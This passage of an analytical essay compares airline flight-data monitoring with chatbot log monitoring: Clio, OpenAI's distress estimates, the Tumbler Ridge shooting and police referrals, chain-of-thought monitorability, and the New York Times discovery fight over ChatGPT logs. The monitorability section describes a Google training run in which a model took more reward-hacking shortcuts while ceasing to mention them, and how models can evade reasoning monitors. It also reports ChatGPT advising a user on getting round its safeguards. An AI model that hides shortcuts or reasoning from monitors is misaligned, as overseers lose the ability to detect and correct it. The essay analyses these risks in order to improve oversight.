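The authorised staff are a little like an airline's gatekeeper, since only they can connect a pattern to a person. But a gatekeeper's job is to learn from pilots, while Anthropic's staff mostly look for users who break its rules. When Claude is at fault, the user is the best person to explain what happened, but Clio provides no way to ask them.

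A suspicious group of conversations can justify reviewing some accounts, correcting a classifier or writing a new test for the next model. It shouldn't lead directly to a ban, and Anthropic does not use Clio's output for automatic enforcement. If 3% of the conversations in a group don't belong there, banning everyone in a group of 1,000 accounts could wrongly punish about 30 people.

Aggregate figures can estimate how often people talk to a chatbot about suicide, but they can't be used to get help to any of those people in an emergency. Clio's makers say it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

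### Whether conversations are alike enough to compare

The second condition for flight data monitoring is that flights are alike enough to compare. Taken as a whole, a chatbot's conversations don't meet it. Suppose that 8% of relationship conversations and 1% of all others carry some risk, and that relationship conversations grow from 5% to 8% of the total. The overall rate rises from 1.35% to 1.56%, an increase of about 16%, even though the chatbot's behavior hasn't changed.

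A standard remedy is to calculate the rate separately for each subject or to hold the mix of subjects constant. Waymo does something similar when it weights human crash rates by where its cars drive. This works only if the subjects stay the same from month to month. Runway 09 is always the same runway, but Clio creates new groups from each sample, and several groups may describe the same behaviour. A company that wants to track a rate needs fixed categories, like those in the ChatGPT study.

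Conversations within a narrow category can be similar enough to compare. Programming sessions share steps such as reading a file and editing it, which is why Stella Laurenzo could spot a change in Claude Code by counting them. Requests to improve a CV are probably similar enough too, but requests for marriage advice probably aren't, because two people can need opposite answers to the same question. *Who's in Charge?* found the most risk in this kind of subject.

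Even good categories cover only the conversations a company can analyse. The published Clio results leave out business customers, and no developer has logs from models that other people download and run.

Condition 2 therefore holds for some tasks on some chatbots, provided the company decides beforehand which tasks to compare and what to measure. This is worth doing, but it gives up Clio's intended advantage of finding problems that nobody had thought to look for.

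## Suicide-related chats, the Tumbler Ridge shooting and harm outside the log

An airliner's recorder captures a hard landing, but a chatbot's log ends when the user stops typing and doesn't show what happens afterwards. Someone who has written about suicide may then ring a friend, go to sleep or make an attempt, and the log looks the same in each case. A better tool than Clio for sorting conversations would not help, because the conversations don't contain this information.

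### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress each week. The percentages below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people are based on 800 million weekly users, the figure in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

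| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, which also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

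Some people show more than one of these signs, so the rows can't simply be added together.

OpenAI first wrote detailed guides to what each kind of sensitive conversation looks like and how the model should reply, and asked outside experts to review its definitions. It then looked for such conversations in real traffic. It calls the results an initial analysis and warns that small differences in method can change them a lot. As in the study of risky Claude conversations, rare mistakes matter. If one user in 2,000 were wrongly counted as suicidal, those users would make up a third of the 0.15%. OpenAI explains that a system can't catch a useful share of the real cases without some false alarms, but it doesn't give its false alarm rate or the share of real cases it catches.

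OpenAI also warns that later figures may not be comparable with these, because its definitions and methods will change. That is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to use the estimates as an airline uses its event rates. If next year's figure were 0.2%, more users might be in danger, or OpenAI might only have widened the definition.

Clinicians played a large part in the work, mostly by judging the chatbot's replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies from a new version of GPT-5 and from earlier models, and marked each as desirable or undesirable. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Two people labelling at random would agree half the time, so this is respectable but leaves plenty of room for dispute. The agreement rate also does not measure whether clinicians could tell from a chat which users were in danger.

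The same goes for the improvements OpenAI reported. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the experts found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. This measures the chatbot's behavior, which the log does contain, but OpenAI had no data that could show whether fewer people came to harm.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that OpenAI's 0.15% is exactly right, and that a detector catches 90% of the people who are planning suicide (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Both of these figures are invented for illustration. Among a million users, the results would be:

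| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning suicide | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not planning suicide | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 12% of the flagged users are suicidal. The detector wrongly flags just 1% of users who aren't suicidal, but there are so many of them that these false alarms far outnumber the suicidal users. For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.14%.

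Across 800 million users, this detector would raise about 9 million flags a week. At five minutes per flag, OpenAI would need roughly 19,000 full-time reviewers. Its current review team is tiny and can't keep up with the disturbing material it already gets, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

Whether 12% is good enough depends on the response. ChatGPT does little harm by showing a helpline number to 100 people when 88 of them don't need it, but sending police to all 100 homes would be hard to defend.

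Flags for murder would be right far less often. If one weekly user in a million were planning to kill someone, which is again an invented figure, the same detector would find 720 of those 800 users and raise 8 million false alarms. Only about one flag in 11,000 would be right. A company therefore can't pass flags straight to the police, and has to rely on human reviewers and evidence from elsewhere.

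OpenAI would also struggle to replace the invented 90% and 99% with real figures. Its staff could read the flagged conversations and discard false alarms, such as conversations about a novel. To count the missed cases, they would have to read conversations that the detector had passed, and in this example only about one in 6,600 of the users it passed is a true case. Even then, staff could not recognise a suicidal person who had only asked ChatGPT for a recipe, or tell which of two people who typed the same sentence meant it, because they would see only what people had chosen to write.

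The company needs outcome data, meaning information on what happened to people after the system acted, including who later attempted suicide. Pilots' reports show airlines what the software missed, but a chatbot company usually gets no equivalent reports. Successful intervention also makes the data harder to interpret, because a user who was in real danger and called the helpline after seeing its number would later look like a false alarm.

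### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Two victims were members of her family, and six were at the local secondary school. The attack also injured 27 people, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

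OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. Over several days in June 2025, she had described scenarios involving gun violence, and an automated system flagged her account. Reviewers found that she had broken the company's rules, and OpenAI closed the account. They also considered whether to tell the police. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

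About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. At the time, OpenAI typically referred only 15 to 30 cases a year. Some staff wanted to refer more, while the legal team argued for users' privacy, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*.

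OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* deliberately limited police referrals to cases involving an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". It excluded self-harm cases because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

The shooter used a second account after the ban. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed her, and the company discovered the account only after her name became public.

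Detection, the threshold for acting and the response are separate steps, and they did not all fail in the same way:

| Step | What happened | What OpenAI has since changed or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The system flagged the first account but missed the second | Better detection of returning users, and regular checks on the settings of its automated systems |
| Threshold for telling police | Reviewers saw no credible and imminent plan | A user need not mention a target, means or time, and behavioural experts help with difficult cases |
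| Response | OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside | Direct contacts with Canadian police |

In June 2025 the first account reached human reviewers, so a more sensitive detector would have made no difference. In an airline's terms, the software had found the exceedance and an analyst had looked at it. The dispute was about what the exceedance meant and who should be told.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account today under the looser criteria. The company had begun revising its criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter of 26 February, so quite possibly before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention rechecking accounts that OpenAI had already banned, which would have been an obvious step under a new threshold. If OpenAI had rechecked them in time, it should have referred this account.

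It is harder to know whether a referral would have saved anyone. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026). Sam Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities (Fortune, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town*, 2026). But the police would have received the tip eight months before the attack, about a person who had described violence without a clear plan, and nobody can say what they would have done.

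Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence, and a central issue is how ChatGPT answered the shooter, who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. A federal judge ordered most of the chats released in December 2026. Mother Jones had already reported that ChatGPT advised her on getting around its safeguards, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

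If that is right, part of the failure was the chatbot's, and the log recorded it. Airlines use flight data monitoring to check how their own crews fly, but most of what OpenAI promised Canada concerns watching its customers, which is closer to policing. Although the company says it trains ChatGPT to respond better, a dangerous answer should trigger an investigation of the model, whatever reviewers conclude about the user.

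### More referrals, with few known results

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. At that pace it would make over 800 a year, at least 25 times as many as before. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown by country or type of threat and didn't say how many referrals led to an arrest. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

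One of the two news reports that OpenAI linked to as evidence concerns a farmer in Brazil. Prosecutors accuse him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Because the police stepped in, nobody can find out whether the referral saved a child's life or the man would never have acted.

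In a clearer case, a 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May 2026, federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. An officer there thought they showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. Police visited the woman and found that she had kept screenshots of threats he had sent her, according to iFeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by USA Today. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies and received eight years' probation.

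The chats were alarming, but they were most useful as a reason to look for evidence outside the log. What he had sent to the woman herself made the case much stronger.

OpenAI reports child exploitation far more often than violent messages. In the first half of 2026 it sent 126,597 reports about child exploitation to the US clearing house for such reports, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. An image of child abuse is itself evidence of a crime, and software can recognise known images by matching them against a list, whereas a violent message may not be followed by any violence.

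### Whether companies should scan and report more

OpenAI already scans conversations automatically. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists that flag possible dangers, and trained reviewers who then read the surrounding conversation. So the argument is mainly about how much to look for and how readily to tell someone.

The main reason to do more is that a chat may be the only warning. The woman in Florida knew her former boyfriend was harassing her, but he had told ChatGPT that she was unaware of his threats to kill her. Canada's AI minister has said that Canadians expect companies to pass on credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). Companies can also look for patterns that no single message reveals, such as a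 fixation that builds over weeks.

One objection is that people who expect to be reported will stop writing down what they feel. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) makes this point about the Florida case and compares it to the dilemma of therapists, who owe their patients confidentiality but may have a duty to protect someone a patient threatens. Airlines protect their pilots to avoid the same kind of self-censorship. If users hold back, the AI company loses the signs it scans for, and some people lose the only place where they were willing to ask for help.

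A therapist also knows the patient and answers to a licensing board, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI works from some text and a company policy. US law lets a platform disclose a user's data in an emergency, but Huxiu notes that it leaves the company to decide where the boundary lies.

More scanning also means more strangers reading private conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that people already read some users' chats, including sensitive ones, to improve OpenAI's models. Users might accept that more easily to prevent a murder than to improve a product, but with millions of false alarms, most of the people whose chats were read would have done nothing wrong.

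The case for wider scanning seems good when the response is mild but poor when it is severe. ChatGPT can suggest a helpline on weak evidence. Telling a parent requires stronger evidence, and OpenAI does so only after trained reviewers have looked at the case, without showing the parent the conversation. Calling the police should require much stronger evidence still. The June 2025 case suggests that OpenAI had set its threshold for calling the police too high, but one case, however terrible, can't show where the threshold should be. To work that out, OpenAI would have to count how many of its referrals were justified and how many attacks were committed by users it had failed to refer.

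### Harms that leave no warning in a single log

Scanning can only find what someone has written. A tenant might ask a chatbot how long she has to appeal an eviction, and it might tell her 30 days when the limit is 14. She thanks it and loses her home three weeks later. Nothing in the exchange looks unusual. A fact-checking program might catch the error if it knew her city and had the current rules, but the log would still not show whether she had relied on the answer.

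Other harms appear only when many cases are put together. Suppose an employer uses a general-purpose model to shortlist job applicants, and from two equally qualified groups of 1,000 people, it picks 300 of one and 260 of the other. Each rejection comes with a plausible reason, so an analyst who read them one at a time might find nothing wrong. The totals are only suggestive, since a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 20. The log also may not record which group an applicant belongs to, and then nobody could calculate the totals by group. The employer could test the model directly by giving it the same application under different names.

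People who have never used the chatbot can also be hurt. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* describes a ChatGPT user who believed his elderly mother was spying on him and trying to poison him. He killed her and then himself. It also mentions harassment, stalking and domestic violence linked to delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. In such cases the log may well contain the delusion, but only as the user tells it. The mother had no conversation to rate or report.

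### What could stand in for the missing outcomes

The third condition for flight data monitoring is that the record captures the harm or a close physical precursor. Chat logs capture neither for most of the serious harms in which chatbots have played a part. A message about suicide is a kind of precursor, but nobody knows how often one comes before an attempt, whereas an airline knows fairly well what a landing above 2.1 g can do to an aircraft. The exception is when the answer itself is the harm, such as usable instructions for a weapon, which a company can look for in its logs.

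Follow-up studies could supply some of the missing information. A company could ask users for permission to contact them weeks later and ask whether they had acted on an answer and how it had turned out. This would work well for the tenant's problem but less well for suicide, because users who have died can't reply and those in the most trouble are the least likely to.

Health records don't depend on a reply. With users' consent, an independent body could act as gatekeeper, matching a company's flags to hospital and death records and giving the company only the totals. These would show how many flagged users were in hospital for self-harm within a month, and how many of the users in hospital for self-harm had been flagged. That would be the first real test of a detector like the hypothetical one.

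If one flagged user in 200 went to hospital for self-harm within a month, and a better way of replying cut this to one in 250, a study would need about 70,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ChatGPT has over a million users a week with signs of suicidal planning, so the difficulty would be getting consent and access to the records.

Researchers could also start from the harm and work backwards, by asking people who have survived a suicide attempt, and similar people who haven't made one, to share their recent chats. Such a study needs hundreds of participants instead of tens of thousands, because researchers don't have to wait for a rare event. But they would have trouble telling whether the chatbot had made people worse or whether people who were already getting worse had talked to it more. For ordinary bad advice, complaint data would be cheaper still.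 A tenants' advice service, for example, could add a question to its form asking whether the person had relied on a chatbot.

Families and clinicians could also send in reports, since they see what happens after the conversation and may notice a kind of harm that nobody had thought to look for. Clinics have an advantage because some of their patients come back. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which has an entry on Tumbler Ridge, can preserve these reports. But like the federal crash reports, they can't show how often harm occurs, and they overrepresent cases that reach the news.

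OpenAI could estimate how many of its alerts are right by following up with the people who receive them. It already alerts some parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress, and in April 2026 it said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. A week after each alert, the company could ask the parent or trusted contact, who would have seen more than the chat, whether there had been a real reason to worry. The replies would be incomplete and sometimes mistaken, and they would not cover anyone the system had failed to flag.

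## A Google training run and the reliability of written reasoning

Hospital records and follow-up questions can show what happened to someone after a chat, but not why the chatbot answered as it did. Many AI models, however, write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which gives a company an apparent explanation to read. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes these as models that "show their working".

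Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Say a company asks an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) to repair a program that fails its tests. The agent might write that the bug is hard to find, and that it could instead make the program return the answers the tests expect. Anyone who reads that sentence learns about the cheat before the agent changes any files.

The reader is often another language model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute study by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reports that such monitors are now common. The monitors review an agent's actions, its reasoning or both.

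An airliner's recorder holds nothing comparable to written reasoning. It can show that the flap came down late, but not that the crew forgot it. In this respect, an AI system could be easier to monitor than an aircraft. Monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind that article, concludes that the leading models are generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. One kind of test changes the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and checks whether the reasoning reveals that the change influenced the answer.

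A chain of thought is a weaker record than flight data because the model being monitored produces it, and the training that shapes the model's behaviour can also shape the text. A flight recorder takes its readings from sensors that work the same way whoever is flying.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Developers try to stop their models from reward hacking, or earning the reward in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty meant for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning too. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the run to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

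The run was small and did not produce a model that Google put into use. The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

| What Google measured | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| How often hacking-related terms appeared | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
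| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model was probably taking more shortcuts and writing about them less, but anyone who watched only the first row would have thought the penalty was working. OpenAI's user ratings had similarly made a more flattering model look better. Google could tell the difference because it also examined the solutions, where a shortcut can show up even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

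The 61% counts terms, so it doesn't mean that the model openly took 61% fewer shortcuts. A rough reconstruction shows how far apart the two can be. It assumes that 100 of every 1,000 solutions used a shortcut at the start, which is an invented figure, and that shortcuts then increased by the same 26% as the features associated with them:

| Per 1,000 solutions | Start of the run | End of the run |
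|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts the reasoning mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts the reasoning leaves out | 11 | 46 |
| Chance of a shortcut if the reasoning mentions none | 1.2% | 5.0% |

The number of shortcuts the model doesn't mention quadruples here, while the number it mentions falls by only a tenth. The terms may have fallen much further because the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it mentioned. The last row matters most for a monitor. Among solutions with innocent-looking reasoning, the share containing a shortcut rises from about one in 80 at the start to one in 20 by the end.

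The model need not have intended to deceive anyone. Suppose a solution earns one point for passing the tests and loses half a point if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest solution earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, while a shortcut that passes earns 0.5 if the reasoning mentions it and 1 if it doesn't. Training makes high-scoring attempts more common, so it favours leaving the shortcut out of the reasoning. It does not favour an honest success over an unmentioned shortcut, because both earn 1.

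*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* calls rewards like these "in conflict". In one of its experiments, a model had to track coin flips. A conflicting penalty on long reasoning led the model to abbreviate, and a reader could no longer be sure what it was working out. Penalties that did not conflict with the task left the reasoning transparent.

Google's penalty seems to have caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in its reasoning. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant. This is only one pair of runs, but the result fits the incentive the penalty created. It is less clear that the penalty also caused the rise in shortcuts, since reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit its tests without such a penalty.

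Not penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning removes the most direct pressure on that reasoning, but some pressure remains. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that the same parts of a model often produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training the model to give answers that look good can also change its reasoning. Even sensible uses of the reasoning can create pressure. If developers repair every training task in which a monitor catches a model cheating, the remaining loopholes will tend to be ones that models exploit without mentioning it.

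### Reasoning that a model doesn't need to write down

A model may also leave something out of its written reasoning because it never needed to write it down. Hard problems take many steps, and writing gives the model somewhere to keep intermediate results. If a harmful plan is too complicated for a model to work out without writing, some of it has to appear in the text. This protection weakens as models become able to do more without writing.

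OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, examines what drives that ability. One factor is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower number means better prediction. Models with lower perplexity after initial training are better at reasoning without writing it down. A company can't easily sacrifice accurate prediction to keep its models readable, because predicting text well is the goal of initial training.

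Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gives the example of GPT-6 Astra. It is reportedly a "looped" model, which can run its calculations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. The post also collects evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are strongly correlated, and draganover asks every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done.

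Wang and colleagues also studied controllability, which is how well a model can change what its reasoning shows when told to. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading models were poor at this. By November, OpenAI was warning that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can improve this ability. The company calls both abilities imperfect proxies for whether a monitor would miss something, but still expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

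The March result was also less general than it sounded. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not exist yet.

From testing models before release, Taylor and colleagues similarly concluded that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

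Mills (2026) points out in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer at the same time. A company that counts alarms from the reasoning may be unable to tell a safer model from a less readable one, since both produce fewer alarms. It could tell them apart by setting up cases where it already knows what the model did and counting how many the monitor catches.

### Whether developers can keep the reasoning informative

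The decline isn't inevitable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for reasoning that carries information about its eventual output. The method doesn't specify which behaviours a monitor will look for and uses no monitor's verdicts, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. When the researchers deliberately made models less monitorable, the method restored much of what was lost. It also made ordinary models' safety-related behaviour easier to predict on three benchmarks.

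Training a model to reason more briefly need not make its reasoning much harder to monitor. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that models trained this way disclosed biasing influences about as often as before. Some methods shortened the reasoning by 40 to 65% without making it less useful for predicting the model's answers to related questions. Where monitorability did decline, it declined more when training had shortened the reasoning more.

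These results are a reason to preserve the written reasoning, but they don't make it an independent record. A developer that trains a model's reasoning to be informative is still shaping that record, and has to check that the training hasn't also taught the model to be selective about what it writes.

Outsiders currently can't do much of that checking. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers give third parties access to the reasoning and publish four indicators: how natural the text is, how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning, how often monitors detect problems, and how much the reasoning helps them do so. An audit found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish only some of these. The proposal treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold. The monitor is part of that chain and can fail because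 it is too weak or colludes with the model it is watching.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends using written reasoning alongside other methods rather than in place of them. That seems right. The Google run suggests that a company should investigate if an agent writes that it plans to cheat, but that the company learns much less if the agent writes nothing of the kind.

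### Records that the model doesn't write

Pilots know that a recorder is running, and this may well make them fly more carefully. If so, the recorder captures the change in their flying, but they can't change the altimeter reading itself.

A chain of thought is more like what a pilot tells the gatekeeper. It may be the only evidence of why something happened, and it may be incomplete or wrong. Google's rule against penalising reasoning serves a similar purpose to an airline's promise not to punish honest mistakes. But a pilot can understand that promise and decide to rely on it, whereas a model has only the habits its training produced, including any that came from indirect pressure.

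So condition 4, that the recorder is independent of what it monitors, fails for written reasoning. It can hold for much of what an agent does:

| Record | What writes it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The software that carries out each call | Why the agent made the call |
| File changes | A system that compares the files before and after | Whether the user wanted the change |
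| Transactions | The bank or the seller | Whether the customer would have approved |
| Written reasoning | The model | Whether it gives the real reason |
| The agent's summary of its work | The model | Whether the work was done properly, or at all |

The records in the first three rows are independent only if the agent can't edit them. An agent with administrator rights might be able to delete or rewrite a log on the machine it is using, so the company should send the log to a separate system that the agent can't change.

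The company can then compare what the model wrote with what it did. One possible trigger is an agent editing a test file without mentioning the edit in its reasoning. There may be an innocent explanation, but an analyst would have a specific change to look at. This trigger would miss an agent that hard-codes the expected answers into the program, which doesn't require editing the test file. To catch that, the company could run the finished program on inputs the agent has not seen. The company should also trust the output of the testing software over an agent's claim that "all tests pass".

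Chatbots that only talk leave fewer independent records, because replying is their only action. The company's servers can store each reply exactly as the user received it, so the log is good evidence of what the chatbot told someone, but not of whether it was true.

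## The New York Times lawsuit and legal access to conversation logs

A log of exactly what a chatbot told someone helps the company's engineers, but it also helps anyone suing the company. Airlines have the same problem with their flight data. US law gives airlines some protection, though less than it may seem.

### What US law protects in flight data

The main protection is a federal regulation, 14 CFR 13.401. The FAA will not use data from an approved flight data monitoring programme in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. According to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), airlines and pilots' associations had said they would leave the voluntary programmes if there were no such rule. The FAA first proposed to give up only punitive uses of the data and keep "remedial" ones, but it dropped the distinction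 because the industry objected strongly.

In return, the airline must follow an FAA-approved plan. It must correct the unsafe trends it finds, tell the FAA about each correction and send in aggregate figures, but it keeps the records of individual flights to itself. If it fails to correct a problem, the FAA can withdraw approval, which ends the protection for new data. The FAA can still act on anything it learns in another way, such as from its own inspectors.

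A second law, 49 USC 40123, and the FAA's Part 193 regulations limit what the agency may disclose, including under freedom of information law. Before the FAA applied this protection to flight data, airlines with approved programmes kept even aggregate figures on their premises, according to the FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2003). The FAA may still publish summaries that name no airline or pilot, for example to warn others about a systemic problem. It may also release data in cases involving criminal or deliberate acts.

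De-identification adds to this protection. Airlines hide crews' names from everyone but the gatekeeper, so the FAA doesn't expect to receive any pilot's identity.

These rules bind the FAA, but they don't stop a passenger's family from suing the airline and demanding its safety records. Courts have disagreed about whether airlines can withhold them. After an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a federal court in Florida recognised a qualified privilege, meaning one that a strong enough need for the evidence can override, for reports that pilots had filed under the airline's safety programme. After a Comair crash at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, a federal court there refused to recognise a privilege. Both rulings were about pilots' reports, but an airline can't safely assume that a court would give its recorder data more protection.

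### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that it copied the newspaper's articles to train models, and other news organisations have brought similar cases. The plaintiffs also say that ChatGPT reproduces their articles in its answers. To prove this, they need those answers, which they can demand through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to produce evidence.

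On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete. Willison notes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and paying customers' API output, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. The duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025.

OpenAI compresses old conversations for storage and can't search their text without unpacking them, according to its court brief, OpenAI (2025). The two sides therefore bargained over a sample. The newspapers and their expert estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations had specific relevance to their claims, which explains why they wanted a large one:

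| Size of sample | Relevant conversations at 0.001% | At 0.006% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion, the newspapers' first proposal | 14,000 | 84,000 |
| 120 million, their later request | 1,200 | 7,200 |
| 20 million, OpenAI's offer | 200 | 1,200 |

Even 200 relevant conversations would let the newspapers estimate the overall rate to within about 14%. But spread over the two years of data they had asked for, that is only about eight conversations a month, too few to show much of a trend.

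The newspapers accepted a sample of 20 million conversations, but the two sides then disagreed about whether OpenAI had to hand over all of them. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed searching the sample for sequences of words from the articles and producing only the conversations that matched. For the rest, classifiers would count what people had used ChatGPT for, without showing anyone the text.

In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. She refused to reconsider in December because OpenAI had not shown how its users' privacy was at risk, given the de-identification and a protective order limiting the conversations' use, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

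District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped phone calls, in which an appeals court wanted disclosure limited to relevant conversations. Stein replied that ChatGPT users, unlike people whose phones are tapped, "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, according to the National Law Review. Nobody disputed that OpenAI legally owned the logs. The court answered the narrower proposal by saying that no case law requires the least burdensome discovery possible, according to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*.

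Users did submit their conversations voluntarily, but someone who writes to ChatGPT about their immigration status hasn't chosen to tell a newspaper's lawyers. The newspapers had a good reason to want more than the matches, because OpenAI's defence depends partly on how people mostly use ChatGPT, and nobody should have to accept a classifier's count without checking it. But a few thousand random conversations would probably have been enough to check it.

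OpenAI also argued that a conversation can still contain private information after names are removed. It cited AOL's 2006 release of searches by 650,000 anonymised users, after which two New York Times reporters identified one of them. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* adds that a larger collection makes it easier to connect details across chats.

OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025, with over 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Judge Wang called that version unusable, and OpenAI produced a less redacted one in January.

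In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A safety analyst would want the same kind of records to check whether a fix had worked.

### The motion over deleted logs

In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI, alleging that the company is hiding important evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In their motion, they accuse OpenAI of destroying billions of conversations after the Times sued, and of continuing to delete logs after the order of May 2025 (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say the deleted conversations included over a million of the 20 million chosen for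 the sample, and that OpenAI replaced them with others.

These are one side's claims, but Judge Wang had said in February that there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied with her order. Sam Altman had publicly called the demand to keep deleted chats inappropriate and promised to fight anything that compromised users' privacy.

Deletions can distort a sample even if it stays the same size. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 copies an article, but copying was ten times as common in the million that disappeared. The original 20 million would have contained about 290 examples. After the missing million were replaced, the sample would contain about 200, almost a third fewer. The sample also left out temporary chats and chats that users had deleted, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Those omissions would also matter in a study of suicide or delusions, because people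 may be especially likely to delete those conversations.

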